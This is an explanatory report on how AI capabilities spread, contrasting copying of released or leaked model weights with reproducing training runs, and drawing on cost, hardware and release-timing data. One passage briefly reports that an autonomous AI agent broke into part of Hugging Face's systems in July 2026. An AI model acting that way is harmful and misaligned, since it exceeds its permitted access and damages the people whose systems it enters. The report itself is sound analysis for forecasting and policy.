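# Copying Released AI Models and Reproducing Their Training: Two Ways a Capability Spreads

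## What is the difference between copying a model and reproducing it?

A modern artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that does arithmetic with them. Anyone who has the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the model. A capability that one developer has achieved can reach other people in two ways. They can get the same weights through a public download, a leak or a theft, which is the copying channel. Or they can train their own model to do the same things about as well, which is the reproduction channel.

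The difference matters for predicting how long only a few organizations will have a capability. Forecasters use the term "lag" for the time between a capability's first appearance in one group of models and its first appearance in another. The first group is often the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date, or the public frontier, which excludes unreleased models. The lag for the same capability can be a few hours if others can copy a model that has it, or a year if they have to reproduce the training.

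### How training produces the weights

Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight, and the weights start out random. During training, the developer feeds the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden. An algorithm measures how far the network's output was from the right answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. The whole computation is called a training run, and "compute" means the amount of calculation it uses, or the chips and money needed to perform it.

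*California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for large AI developers, defines a model weight much as engineers do, as a numerical parameter that is adjusted in training and helps determine how inputs become outputs.

After developers collect and clean their data, they train the model in two main stages. The first and largest, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of general information but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn the base model into something people want to use by training it on worked examples and rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, they also reward answers that a computer verifies as correct. This stage needs less compute but a lot of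 human labour, which artificially generated data is reducing.

Someone who wants to match a current model has to match both stages. The same report attributes a growing share of progress since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, so a good base model probably gets an imitator less far than it did in 2020. A figure for "the compute behind a model" is also ambiguous unless it specifies which stages it includes. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later reinforcement learning (training by reward) or fine-tuning (further training that starts from existing weights).

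### The file and what it can do

Copying a model duplicates its file of weights, and with it the model's capabilities, such as writing working software or explaining a virology protocol. Reproducing a model means training another one that has the same capabilities. The new model's weights will be different, because two training runs that start from different random values produce different weights even when the data and code are the same.

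A copy is identical to the original, bit for bit, and does whatever the original does on the same software, so a copier doesn't have to prove that the two match. A reproducer has to show that the new model is comparable, which takes tests and a judgement about what counts as close enough. The usual tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between benchmark scores and usefulness in practice. The date of a copy is a matter of record, at least in principle, but the date of a reproduction depends on the test used, so the same pair of models can show a short lag on one benchmark and a long one on another.

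Copying and reproduction also spread flaws differently. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that when many applications are built on a few open models, the applications inherit the same weaknesses and can fail together. Separately trained models have less in common, but attackers may still be able to find weaknesses in a private model by studying a similar one that can be downloaded.

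A product such as ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. A copy of a model's weights does not include those other parts, or the knowledge of how to train the model. Tse and colleagues, who generally favour openness, concede that repeating the training from end to end also requires the data and the training code. A copier gets the released model's level of capability and can build on it. An organisation that has reproduced a model also has a team and code that can train the next one, which may be worth more than the model.

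### Cottier's four mechanisms

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* sorts the ways in which AI technology spreads, using case studies that Ben Cottier carried out mostly in 2022 on models resembling OpenAI's GPT-3. Cottier defines diffusion as an actor acquiring an existing artifact, which can be code, a dataset or an algorithmic insight as well as a trained model. The study covers four mechanisms of diffusion.

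| Mechanism | Cottier's definition | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The original authors make the artifact public, or permit someone else to | Copying, if the artifact is the weights; otherwise an aid to reproduction |
| Replication | An actor trains a model from random starting weights, with an architecture identical to an existing model's, and its performance differs by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks | Reproduction |
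| Incremental research | An actor makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better artifact | Reproduction |
| Multiple discovery | Two actors independently arrive at the same idea or result | Reproduction |

Multiple discovery can help us judge how much difference a decision to publish made. If a second developer would have developed the same capability anyway, the first developer's secrecy did little to delay its spread.

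The table omits leaks, espionage and extortion because they played no apparent part in the cases under study. They count as copying, since the new holder gets the original file. In 2022, Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them within 12 days, according to Solaiman (2023) in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Theft is harder to document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but a competent thief would keep the theft from becoming public.

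Cottier's definition of replication is too strict for forecasting. It requires an identical architecture, and its 2% threshold is, as Cottier says, somewhat arbitrary. In the Rethink Priorities case studies, only Meta's OPT-175B qualified as a replication of GPT-3, and it only just met the threshold. Nine other models of the same class came out of incremental research. Their developers could presumably have replicated GPT-3 but preferred to build something different or better, as laboratories with that much money usually do. A forecaster who counted only replications would conclude that one organisation had caught up, when several had. A capability spreads when somebody new has it, whatever the architecture. "Reproduction" is the better word for this wider class, which includes any independently trained model of comparable capability, whether or not its developers meant to imitate the original.

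Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, and the fine-tuning of weights that someone else released do not fit neatly under either copying or reproduction.

### What a release contains

Developers usually release some parts of a model and withhold others. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Some releases also include the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use. People often call any downloadable model "open source", and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase for a release of architecture and weights. Later writers prefer "open-weight" because most such releases withhold the training data and code.

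Solaiman divides what a developer can release into access to the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help them replicate it. Copying a model requires its weights, which belong to the first group, and any code needed to run them. Reproducing it draws on the third group, which consists of the technical paper, the training code, the configuration settings and the measurements that engineers logged during training. Solaiman places training data in the risk analysis group, but notes that nobody can replicate the same model without its original data.

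The Rethink Priorities estimates all suggest that a published recipe shortens the work of reproducing a model, especially for weaker organisations, but does little to reduce the cost of chips. Publishing every hyperparameter (a setting that engineers choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment) saves an imitator about 8% of the total compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 20%. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, by about two months in building its GPT-NeoX-20B model, and delayed Meta, which had more resources, by about two weeks. Missing datasets and data-processing code delayed EleutherAI by roughly another four weeks. These figures are one researcher's best guesses, and the intervals are wide.

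A developer can help others reproduce a model without releasing any files, by showing that the approach works. Cottier judges that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something like GPT-3, but lacked the insight that it would be so useful. OpenAI's paper gave them that insight. So even when others can't copy a closed model, news of its success can considerably speed up their efforts to reproduce it.

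### The two channels compared

Copying a model is fast because it only requires transferring files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Anyone reproducing the model has to assemble chips, data and staff before starting a training run that lasts weeks or months.

Reproducing a model costs more than copying it, and each new reproduction brings that larger cost again. The first developer of a leading model spends hundreds of millions of dollars. After the model is released, anyone copying it needs only some storage and bandwidth, while anyone reproducing it needs a training run of their own. Later runs may be cheaper than the first, but each developer still has to pay for its own.

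Far more people can run a copy of a released model than can reproduce one. Anyone with a disk can store a copy, but running it is harder. Solaiman observed in 2023 that ordinary consumer hardware was unlikely to support large models, and Tse and colleagues argue that the compute and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest open-weight models concentrate the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. In 2022 Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could run a GPT-3-like model on their own setup. Cottier was 85% confident that the only organisations publicly known to have built one were companies doing machine-learning research with more than $10 million in capital, or collaborations that included such a company.

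A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a file, which puts off casual users, but copies on other people's disks survive. Seger and colleagues write that "there is no 'undo' function", and add that a developer who finds a flaw after release cannot make anyone install the fix. People who want to exploit the flaw have every reason not to install it. Reproduction is easier to reverse as long as the new developer keeps the weights private. That developer can patch, restrict or delete the model, and a government with authority over the company can order it to do so. However, the staff keep the know-how, and a published recipe is as hard to recall as published weights.

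### How one channel opens the other

If the first developer keeps its weights closed and secure, nobody else can copy the capability until another developer reproduces it and releases the resulting model. After one such release, anyone can copy it. The wait is therefore the shortest total time that any one developer takes to build the model and then release it.

Copying and reproduction both matter when forecasting how a capability spreads. According to Rethink Priorities, none of the nine GPT-3-like models that preceded OPT-175B had widely accessible weights, so for about two years the capability spread almost only among large laboratories. Then Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers on request, and copying soon gave more people such a model than training had. A forecast of public access based on the first reproduction would have been far too early, while one based on public availability would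 have missed most of the companies that already had the capability.

Published datasets, smaller models, software tools and descriptions of methods all make it easier to train an unreleased large model. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. Withholding one model's weights therefore slows reproduction less than one might expect if these other resources are public.

These links complicate the common shortcut of combining every route into a single number. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of the decision to withhold weights, gives each class of actor one overall rate that covers independent development, theft, leakage, distillation, access bought through intermediaries and releases by competitors. This is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is constant, the average wait is one divided by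 the rate, so the model's baseline assumption of 0.70 a year for defenders means an average wait of about 1.43 years. The rates of the different routes can be added together if the routes are independent, but that is doubtful because a competitor can release only what it has already built. Anything that makes training cheaper therefore hastens both independent development and competitors' releases.

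## How fast does a released model spread, and who can run it?

A released model's weights can reach anyone with enough disk space within hours, but memory, money and engineering limit who can run the largest models.

### From announcement to download

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording four dates for each model: when the developer announces it, when outsiders can use it through a hosted service, when they can download the weights, and when a particular group of users can run it. The first three are usually easy to find. The fourth differs from user to user, and there is no public log of it.

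| Model | Announced | Weights available to anyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size (OpenAI) | February 2019 | November 2019 | 264 days |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 24 February 2023 | About a week later, through a leak | About 7 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | Same day | None |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |

OpenAI deliberately released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. It published a version with 124 million parameters (weights) in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, while OpenAI and four research organisations studied how people might misuse the model. The full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. In a Cornell survey, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to go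 ahead. Other organisations had released larger language models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. OpenAI had the full model all along, so the 264 days between the first and last releases reflect its publication policy.

DeepSeek released R1's weights on the day it announced the model, under the permissive MIT licence and with six smaller distilled versions. Meta and OpenAI also released the weights of Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss on the first day. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* chose its cases to show different paths to release, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate the typical delay.

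Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, opened hosted access to Kimi K3 at once and promised the weights by 27 July, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Other companies had time to prepare. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models on servers, previewed K3 support a week early and had it working on release day (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already selling access that day through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.

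K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The threshold is $20 million in revenue over twelve months, counting affiliates. This may slow a law-abiding cloud company, but it doesn't stop someone who has the file and ignores the terms.

After a model is published, other people upload mirrors (copies on other accounts or sites) and compressed versions. The usual compression method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and loses some accuracy. Unsloth AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking-GGUF* contains versions of an earlier Moonshot model that range from 16 bits per weight down to about 2. K3 can't be compressed as much because Moonshot already publishes it at roughly 4 bits per weight. Even at 2 bits, it would take up about 700 gigabytes.

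### Leaks and theft

Someone can also copy a model without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Other users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

The leaked models soon ran on ordinary machines. On 11 March, fifteen days after Meta's offer, the programmer Simon Willison got the smallest one working on a laptop, using a script that cut its file to 4 gigabytes (Willison, 2023). The next day another programmer ran LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer (Willison, 2023, *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*). Someone else fitted the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, onto a single data-centre chip.

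In a U.S. Senate (2023) letter, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta that the leak was predictable, and asked how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. The number of recipients matters a lot. Suppose a developer gives a file to 1,000 people, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Release to a large group of approved users is probably best treated as public release with a short and uncertain delay.

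There is much less evidence about theft from a developer that has shared its weights with nobody. Meta had already handed out LLaMA before it leaked, and Stability AI was planning to publish Stable Diffusion when someone leaked it in 2022, so neither case shows how long a company can protect weights it means to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public theft up to December 2025, so any annual rate a forecaster assigns to theft is largely a guess.

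### Withdrawn releases

Microsoft has twice withdrawn a model after release, and copies stayed in circulation both times. In April 2024 its researchers released WizardLM-2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The team's post on Hugging Face shows that two of the three versions carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute the files.

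VibeVoice-TTS, which turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of conversation between up to four voices, lasted longer. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September after finding that people had used it in unintended ways, according to the notice in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). Microsoft took down the larger version of the model the same day, but a user had uploaded a full copy to Hugging Face the day before. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror, offers that copy and the deleted code, which it took from a community project. The original MIT licence still covers the weights.

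### Downloading Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer them in about three hours and seven minutes.

The published file is somewhat larger. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out computing power, measured it at 1,560.94 gigabytes, or about 4.46 bits per parameter. K3's number format, MXFP4, stores a shared 8-bit scale for each block of 32 weights, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight, about half of the difference. Most of the rest presumably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision. Downloading the file takes just under three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about a day and a half on a home connection at a tenth of that speed.

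Data centres are much faster. Hyperstack downloaded the file to four servers at once in about 32 minutes, averaging 0.8 gigabytes per second per server. For a company with a similar connection, the transfer time is too short to matter in a forecast measured in weeks.

### How many chips does it take?

To run at a useful speed, a model has to be loaded into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It activates 16 of its 896 experts per token, or about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. This reduces computation, but all the experts have to be loaded because the next token may need different ones.

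Dividing the file size by a chip's advertised memory gives the smallest number of chips that could hold the weights. Working installations use more.

| NVIDIA chip | Advertised memory | Chips to hold the weights | Chips in a working setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 (Hyperstack) |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 (vLLM) |
| B200 | 180 GB | 9 | 16 (vLLM) |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (vLLM) |

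(An H100 actually holds about 85 gigabytes, so 19 might just do.)

The working setups need extra memory partly because the software stores intermediate results for every conversation in progress. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a configuration file written before the weights came out, put the minimum at 1,680 gigabytes. A server usually holds eight chips, and eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes in total, so a user needs two H200 servers. Eight B200s also have too little memory. Eight B300s have enough, though vLLM warns that K3 "can barely fit" on them.

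The H100 figure also depends on how the software divides the model. The usual method, tensor parallelism, gives every chip an equal slice of each layer, so the number of chips must divide evenly into both the 96 attention heads (units that relate tokens to one another) in each of K3's layers and the model's internal width of 7,168 numbers. The largest number that does is 32. Sixteen also works, but each chip would have to hold about 98 gigabytes, which is more than an H100 can. A user with 20 H100s therefore can't run K3 this way, even though they have enough memory for the weights.

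Moonshot recommends a larger system than any of these, with at least 64 accelerators, presumably to serve many users at once. The instructions for Huawei hardware in vLLM's *Kimi K3* call for four Atlas 800 A3 servers. A hospital or a small university could download K3 but would have no hardware to run it on. It could rent the hardware, but it would need the money to do so and the skill to run the model.

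### From a copy to a working model

The day after the K3 release, Hyperstack's engineers rented four servers with a total of 32 H100s. Once the download had finished, they started the software and had a working model eleven minutes later. Loading the weights took about five of those minutes. At the company's standard price of $80 an hour for the cluster, the download and start-up cost less than $60.

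This is close to a best case. Hyperstack sells the machines, so it had a reason to make the job look easy, and its engineers started from a configuration that the makers of SGLang, another serving program, had already published. The guide advertises K3's full context, which lets the model consider about a million tokens of text at once. But according to the log from the same run, the cluster had memory for only 140,352 tokens in total, so it could not have handled a million-token document.

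Other users had more trouble. One reported on Hugging Face that vLLM's K3 software put about 130 gigabytes of weights on each H200, compared with 103 for SGLang. This left vLLM room for a context of only about 22,000 tokens, which the user considered unusable. A setting that vLLM's configuration file recommends for this family of chips also caused an error, because it works only on the newer generation. Bugs like these usually last days or weeks, but because of them, general use begins later than the date the weights appear.

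The skill required to run a released model has probably fallen since 2022. That year, Rethink Priorities estimated that running one copy of BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, would take a top computer science graduate three months of work. Hyperstack's guide gives K3 users the commands to paste in, though someone still has to understand the commands when they fail.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* models this gap. Let T be the time at which an actor would get an adequate substitute without the release, and let ℓ be the time the actor needs to get the released weights working. If the release happens at time zero, the actor has the capability at min(T, ℓ). The paper varies ℓ from zero to nine months for defenders and for sophisticated attackers. Under its illustrative assumptions, immediate release with safeguards does better than giving defenders an early copy only if defenders get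 the public weights working sooner than attackers do, even though both groups receive them at the same time.

### What it costs to run a copy

In 2022 Cottier also estimated, for Rethink Priorities, that using a GPT-3-like model on the largest scale that made practical sense would cost $2.6 million in compute (90% confidence interval $950,000 to $6.2 million). That was about 20% of the compute cost of developing such a model (interval 10% to 68%). Based on the central estimates, someone who copied the model and deployed it on that scale would have paid about a sixth as much for compute as someone who both developed and deployed it.

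Smaller uses cost far less. Running one copy of BLOOM for a day would have cost about $240 and produced 150 million English words. Generating the same amount of text with GPT-3 through OpenAI's service would have cost $4,000. Producing text equal to 1% of all tweets for a year would have cost about $160,000 in compute, plus $250,000 in wages.

These estimates are now out of date. Renting a K3 cluster costs $80 an hour, eight times as much as that BLOOM setup, or about $700,000 a year if it runs continuously. Current models also produce a lot of text that the user doesn't read. When Hyperstack asked K3 to introduce itself in one sentence, 109 of the 135 tokens it generated were reasoning before the answer.

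Most people who want to use K3 are therefore better off paying to use a copy that someone else runs. At $15 per million output tokens, $80 buys about 5.3 million tokens. To produce that many in an hour, a private cluster has to generate nearly 1,500 tokens a second, ignoring the charge for input. vLLM measured 370 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of NVIDIA's fastest chips, with a small helper model predicting tokens in advance to speed up output. A private cluster makes financial sense only for an organisation that can keep it busy with many requests at once.

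Hosted prices vary widely between models. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives an average cost per task, on one set of economically useful tasks, of $0.95 for K3, $0.47 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $2.75 for the closed Claude Fable 5. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cost of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network attack at about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have been different.

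Some users have reasons to pay more for a private copy. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. An attacker might value the same privacy and freedom from refusals.

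### Consumer hardware

K3 is far too large for a home computer. The biggest consumer graphics cards hold about 32 gigabytes, so even a 2-bit version would need 22 of them. But frontier capabilities reach home computers fairly quickly through smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

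By late November 2026 the list had a newer estimate for open-weight models of any size, but not for consumer hardware. That month Willison used Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, on a laptop to repeat an example from a new paper in which leading models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, interpreted another model's raw weights. One example can't establish a lag, but it suggests that the 2025 estimate is not wildly out of date.

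The consumer lag mostly measures how long reproduction takes. Before a laptop can match last year's frontier model, some developer has to train a much smaller model that performs as well, and then publish it. Nobody does this by compressing the frontier model's file, which in most cases was never public. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters is about 13.5 gigabytes, and even the slow home connection can download that in less than twenty minutes. The research and training before publication take up almost all of the year.

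## What does it take to reproduce a training run, and does it get cheaper?

A developer who wants to match a model without its weights needs compute for the final training run and for the experiments and failed attempts that come before it. The developer also needs data, engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, and knowledge of which methods work. Before anyone pays for all this, someone has to believe the project will succeed. Cottier's study of GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, is probably the fullest public account of what these inputs cost.

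### GPT-3 and its imitators

DeepMind, a sister company of Google, had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months. Rethink Priorities dates Gopher to December 2020, but outsiders learned of it much later because DeepMind held back its paper for an estimated nine months. Other companies had comparable models from May 2021. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with its PaLM model.

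None of these developers seems to have set out to rebuild GPT-3, but two other groups did. The volunteer research group EleutherAI got free chips from the cloud company CoreWeave, but only managed to train a 20-billion-parameter model, using about 30% of GPT-3's compute. Meta succeeded with OPT-175B, which it published in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

The 23 months between GPT-3 and Meta's replication overstates how long replication takes once a capable company decides to do it. Cottier estimates that Meta's project lasted 78 days, including 33 days of training, and that the paper came out four months later. Since the paper appeared in May 2022, the work began around October 2021, nearly 17 months after GPT-3. Meta may have been waiting for cheaper chips, or may not have wanted its own version of GPT-3 until then.

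Meta also spent much less than OpenAI had, according to the Rethink Priorities estimates. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Total compute cost, with experiments and failed attempts | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
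| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, mainly because NVIDIA had brought out a better chip. The A100s that Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's V100s, and in 2022 the two rented for similar prices on Google Cloud. NVIDIA's free Megatron-LM software, which spreads the training of a large model over many chips, also helped Meta. OpenAI had built tools to do the same for GPT-3 but never published them.

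Meta could have saved even more if it had started a few months later. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. In March 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Cottier applied its formula and found that a model with only 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should predict text as well as GPT-3 does. Training that model takes about 1.05 × 10^23 operations, a third as many as GPT-3, and the saving requires no new hardware. The smaller model also needs much less compute to run.

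### Money and skill

Cottier ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle for GPT-3's imitators, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. Data and ideas mattered much less. Rethink Priorities estimates that compute for an average project cost 16 times as much as salaries (90% confidence interval 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as GPT-3's unprocessed dataset, which Cottier puts at $660,000.

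Salaries understate how hard it was to find the right people. Cottier thinks that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters, and in 2022 few people had any. He also modelled how far money can make up for a lack of skill. In his model, the total compute bill for a project is

Q × P × K × D ÷ U

where Q is the number of operations in the final run and P is the list price per operation on rented chips. K is total compute spending divided by spending on the final run, so it grows with every experiment and failed attempt. D is the fraction of the list price that the developer really pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that its software achieves.

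For GPT-3 on A100s, Q × P is about $816,000. A top laboratory would pay about $980,000 if it owned its chips (D = 0.3), ran them at half their theoretical speed (U = 0.5) and spent as much on experiments as on the final run (K = 2). A less experienced team would pay about $8.6 million for the same model if it rented chips at a one-year discount (D = 0.63), ran them at 30% of their theoretical speed (U = 0.3) and spent five times the cost of the final run in total (K = 5).

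Rethink Priorities estimates that with about $2 million for compute ($500,000 to $5 million), only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million ($3 million to $30 million), four people with two years of combined full-time experience on billion-parameter models could have done it, because the budget would have covered their mistakes. Cottier was 70% confident that these conclusions were roughly right. He admits that his estimation model is crude, and that a team's chip utilization probably doesn't rise linearly with its experience.

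### Compute budgets since GPT-3

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D), roughly a hundred times Cottier's estimate for the whole GPT-3 project. Only about a tenth went into the final training runs of its released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with that of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which had to disclose theirs when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

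| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The last column covers every model that each company released over about a year, so a single model usually cost less. The shares are estimates. Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' total spending from their stock prospectuses, but calculated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, the likely chip utilization and an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about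 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments.

The rest of the money goes to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. If the leader spends nine dollars finding out what works for every dollar it spends on the final run, a follower that already knows what works could avoid most of that spending. Final runs should then make up a larger share of followers' compute. That is true of MiniMax, at least if Hailuo counts, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and followers also pay for their own research unrelated to imitation. But the data don't support assuming that a follower has to pay only for the final run.

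Budgets have kept growing since then. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total compute spending was more than ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, though that sum also covers running models for customers.

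A larger budget can't eliminate all of the time needed to reproduce a training run. The training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027 and sees economic reasons not to train for longer. A follower doesn't need the longest possible run, but even one that learned all of a closed model's secrets on release day might need three months to train its own.

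### Data, people and know-how

Data has probably become a bigger obstacle since 2022. The raw text for GPT-3 cost less than a million dollars, but OpenAI and Anthropic now have billions of dollars in data-related costs, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026). Some of this money pays for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model can practise and a program can check the result. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025. A follower can avoid some of these costs by using public datasets or training on another model's outputs.

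The companies that follow the frontier are still fairly small. Dolphin Research, an investment research firm, puts MiniMax at under 400 staff and Zhipu (Z.ai) at under 1,000, with about three quarters of them in R&D. They also pay less. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Cottier's ranking still holds on cost, since compute takes more than half of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai (Epoch AI, *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*). But the leaders can outbid everyone else for the best people, and a shortage of experience may hold a project back without showing up in its accounts.

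Know-how moves between companies when researchers publish, gossip or change jobs. News of a success also helps others reproduce it, as it did with GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published its GPT-3 and scaling papers, it would have taken another six months (90% confidence interval 1 to 18) for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it.

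A small team can get far with a rough description of a model, as an example from biology shows. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, but DeepMind released only a broad outline of its design. Seven months later, a group of academics had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI calculates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several other laboratories released similar models within months.

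Developers know that such information is useful to their rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but judged the need for shared safety measures more important.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

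Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the falling cost of reproduction with a simple model. A developer's money buys a number of operations, which depends on the price and quality of chips. The operations then buy a level of performance, which depends on the training methods. In symbols,

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the performance of the finished model. Chips and methods both improve with time. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

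Image recognition shows how large the access effect can be. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that correctly classified 93% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5, an average fall of nearly fourfold a year.

If the cost of a training run falls by a factor of r each year, a run that first cost C will cost C ÷ r^t after t years. Suppose r is 3 and the original run cost $100 million. An equivalent run costs about $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. A company with only $10 million has to wait ln(10) ÷ ln(3) years, or about two years and one month.

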